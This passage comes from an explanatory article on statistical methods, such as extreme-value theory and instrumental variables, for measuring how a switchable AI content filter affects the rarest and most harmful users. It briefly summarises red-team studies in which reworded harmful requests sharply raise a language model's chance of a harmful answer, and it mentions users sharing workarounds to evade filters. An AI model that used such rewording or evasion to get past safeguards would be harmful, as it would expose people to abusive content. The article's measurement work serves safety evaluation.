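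The formula also assumes that users are independent. If each abusive person runs five accounts that behave alike, the number of accounts required rises from 260,000 to 1.3 million. A workaround that spreads among friends also raises the number required, because the harm they cause then increases together.

Measuring the size of an effect takes more data than detecting it. When we can observe a power-law tail directly, the standard error of a high percentile is about 1/(α√m) of its value, where m is the number of users above it. With 260,000 users, m is 260, so the estimate of 51.0 has a standard error of about 1.6.

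Estimates that use the instrument are less precise. With the same number of users, the standard error is about 2.6 for the complier effect of −15.8 and about 4.2 for the IVQR effect of −25.5. With 10,000 users in each half, the IVQR standard error would be roughly 22, nearly as large as the effect.

Much of the noise in the complier estimate comes from the subtraction, because never-takers in the two halves don't cancel exactly in any one sample. This makes the estimate of the compliers' 99.9th percentile without the filter as uncertain as if we could identify the compliers but had 5.5 times fewer of them.

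### Extrapolating the tail with an instrument

When few users lie beyond a percentile, an analyst can estimate the shape of the tail from less extreme users and extrapolate. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which divides the harm of each user above a threshold by that threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. This average estimates 1/α, where α is the tail index.

The Hill estimator needs a sample from the distribution in question, and no such sample exists for compliers without the filter, because the log mixes them with never-takers. Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity*, developed a method that works without one:

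1. Estimate the compliers' distributions of harm with and without the treatment, using weights that do the same job as Imbens and Rubin's subtraction.
2. For each distribution, choose a threshold, t, beyond which the tail looks like a power law. Their simulations use the 97.5th percentile.
3. Estimate α from how quickly the estimated share of compliers above y falls beyond the threshold. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope −α.
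4. Extend each tail to the percentile of interest with q(s) = t × [P(Y > t)/(1 − s)]^(1/α), and take the difference.

In the invented example, the compliers' 97.5th percentile without the filter is 6.32. Extending to the 99.9th percentile multiplies this value by (0.025/0.001)^(1/2) = 5, which gives 31.6. The same calculation with the filter gives 15.8.

Analysts often compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many samples redrawn from the data, but it performs poorly in the tail. Sasaki and Wang instead draw many subsamples, re-estimate α in each, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the resulting effects vary, after adjusting for the subsamples' smaller size.

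They tested the method on simulated populations with equal numbers of compliers, never-takers and always-takers, in which the true effect on compliers had a size of 1 at every percentile. The most extreme percentile they tried had only 1 in 200 compliers beyond it. At that percentile, the standard deviation of the estimates was more than 10 with samples of 2,500 people, 0.50 with 5,000 and 0.35 with 10,000. With samples of 10,000, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 92% to 95% of samples, depending on the percentile.

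These results are encouraging, but the simulated tails had an α of 10, which makes extrapolation much easier. Under a pure power law, harm at the 99.9th percentile is only 1.26 times harm at the 99th when α is 10, compared with 3.16 times when α is 2, as in the example.

Sasaki and Wang also applied the method to the JTPA job-training trial, where earlier studies had found positive effects in the middle of the earnings distribution. Among compliers, training had a statistically significant negative effect on log wages between the 1.9th and 2.5th percentiles. From the 0.2nd to the 1.7th percentile, the estimates were negative but the confidence intervals included zero.

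The evidence of harm therefore covers only a narrow band that excludes the very lowest earners. It also doesn't show that training hurt particular people. Still, it is a useful warning for anyone studying safeguards, because an effect can change sign in the tail. For example, a filter might lower the 90th percentile of harm but raise the 99.9th.

### How much depends on the tail index

Small errors in α matter a great deal. Suppose the 99th percentile of harm is exactly 10:

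| Tail index (α) | Extrapolated 99.9th percentile | Extrapolated 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 38.7 | 150 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 100 |
| 2.3 | 27.2 | 74 |

A treatment effect combines two such errors. Suppose the compliers' 99th percentile is 10 without the filter and 5 with it. The true effect at the 99.9th percentile is −15.8. If the developer estimates α as 1.7 without the filter and 2.3 with it, the estimated effect is −25.1. If the two estimates are swapped, it is −7.8.

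Assuming both tails have the same α would narrow this range to between −19.4 and −13.6. That assumption is correct if the filter cuts everyone's harm by the same proportion, but not if the filter gets steadily less effective the more harmful the user is, a possibility the developer presumably wants to test.

With enough data, sampling error in α becomes manageable. The Hill estimator's standard error is about α divided by the square root of the number of users above the threshold, so when α is 2, 44 such users reduce it to about 0.3. Choosing the threshold is harder. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that a high threshold leaves few observations, while a low one may include people whose outcomes don't yet follow a power law. The paper recommends plotting the estimates against the threshold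 and choosing the first region where they are stable.

Extrapolation adds limited precision within the range of the data. Even if the tail follows a power law exactly, extrapolating from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th gives a standard error only about 21% smaller than estimating the 99.9th directly. Starting from the 90th percentile increases the reduction to 53%, but the estimate then depends mostly on users who do fairly little harm.

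Extrapolation helps more when the percentile lies beyond the data. In simulations with 1,000 observations, Deuber and colleagues found that once the expected number of observations beyond the percentile fell below one, ordinary estimates were strongly biased, while extrapolated estimates were nearly unbiased. Their theory also limits how far an analyst can extend the tail for a given amount of data.

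Extrapolation can also miss a change among the users who cause the most harm. In a trial with a million accounts, 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile. If 200 of these users share a workaround, the other 9,800 largely determine the fitted tail. The extrapolated 99.99th percentile could then make the filter appear to work well on people who have learned to evade it.

### Extreme-value methods without an instrument

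Most methods for estimating extreme treatment effects do not use an instrument. They assume that recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both a person's choice of treatment and the outcome.

Deuber and colleagues use these characteristics to estimate each person's probability of having the treatment. They then adapt the Hill estimator by giving more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their characteristics. In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 people, their method had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time.

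Two papers from September 2026 build on this work. In *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the earlier estimator's dependence on where a scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to everyone's score doesn't change the difference between two percentiles, but it changes Deuber and colleagues' estimate of that difference. If the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are 10 and 31.6, they become 20 and 41.6. Their ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.1, so the tail looks lighter. Yu and colleagues avoid this by using differences between percentiles. Their estimates were also more stable as the threshold changed, but generally varied more from sample to sample. The correction matters more for a severity score with an arbitrary zero than for a count of harmful images, which has a natural one.

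Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate separate extreme effects for people with different characteristics. Their simulations show that extrapolation can make estimates worse. With 1,000 people and a level that only one person in 2,000 exceeds, the average errors of their two estimators were 1.3 to 2.4 times as large as those of ordinary weighted quantile regression in two of the three settings. With 50,000 people, both estimators did better than quantile regression in all three settings, even at a level that only one person in 100,000 exceeds.

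They also estimated the effect of college on the hourly wages of 805 young Americans. At the 99.9th percentile, the estimates ranged from about $28 to $66, depending on a person's region, family income and test score. These figures depend almost entirely on the fitted tail, because a sample of this size is expected to include fewer than one person above that percentile. They also depend on the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture why some people went to college.

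For a safeguard that users can switch off, this assumption is usually the bigger problem. In the invented example, the log doesn't record intent, so estimates from any of these methods would tend towards the misleading gap of 79.1.

These methods would be much more useful for measuring the effect of a randomly assigned default. The developer can treat the default as the treatment, and random assignment guarantees that the assumption about confounding holds. The analyst also knows which half each account is in, and can therefore apply the Hill estimator directly.

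### Forecasts of rare model behaviour

AI researchers have used extreme-value theory for a related problem, predicting failures too rare to appear before a model's release. Jones and colleagues tried to do this from small tests. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and in most experiments they measured how likely the tested model was to give one particular harmful answer. From as few as 100 queries, they took the ten with the highest probabilities, fitted a straight line to the tail on the transformed scale, and extended it.

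Forecasts based on 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability among 90,000 queries 86% of the time. Across all settings for this task, that share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

The difference was larger in forecasts of the share of queries whose probability of harm exceeds a set threshold. The tail method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven and the simpler method by a factor of at least 2,000, so a model of ordinary queries can evidently be very inaccurate in the tail.

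Angell and colleagues tested how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 28% chance for the most harmful rewording.

They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share r of queries has a probability of harm above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that chance is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts presumably contained rewordings of the same requests. Predicting the results of new requests would be harder.

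Even an accurate forecast of a tail doesn't measure how a safeguard changes it. Both studies hold the distribution of queries fixed, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A user who rewords a refused request might raise the chance of a harmful answer from almost zero to one in four.

Forecasting doesn't remove self-selection. Even if the forecasts for users who keep the filter and users who switch it off were exact, we would still be comparing two different groups of people. A safeguard study may therefore need both extreme-value theory, to make up for a shortage of extreme cases, and an instrument, to account for users choosing their own setting.

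Forecasts can still help a developer plan a trial, because a rough prediction of how many users will exceed a given level of harm can be used to check whether the trial will be large enough. Forecasts are less useful for judging a filter that halves harm, because a tenfold error in either forecast could hide the effect.

### Alternatives to a percentile

A developer can measure harm by the share of users above a fixed level instead of by a percentile. This share is easier to estimate, and the sample-size formula applies to it directly. Ties at zero don't affect it, and dividing by the share of compliers works for it. In the example, the filter lowers the share of compliers above 51.0 from 0.038% to 0.010%.

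The level should mean something in practice, such as the number of abusive images at which moderators would suspend an account. The developer should choose it before seeing the results, because among many levels, one will probably show a large effect by chance.

However, the share of people above a level doesn't reflect how far above it they are. If the level is 51 images, the share doesn't change when a filter reduces someone's harm from 1,000 images to 60, but it falls when the filter reduces it from 52 to 50. Reporting shares for a few levels reduces this problem, though estimating them at the higher levels requires far more users.

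Another option is the average harm among the worst 0.1% of users, which does reflect the drop from 1,000 to 60. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and Yen that estimates treatment effects on such tail averages. For a power-law tail, the average equals the percentile multiplied by α/(α − 1). In the example without the filter, the average is about 102, twice the 99.9th percentile of 51.0. With the same percentile and an α of 1.5, it would be 153.

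Tail averages are hard to estimate when the tail is heavy. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so a single user can dominate the average and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. Counting at most 500 images per user would solve this, but it would ignore reductions above 500.

With any of these measures, estimating the effect on everyone still requires either assuming rank similarity or reporting a range. For a trial of a default, the share above a fixed level is probably the best main measure because it needs the fewest assumptions about the tail. For abusive images, each of which may have a different victim, the capped tail average is also worth reporting.
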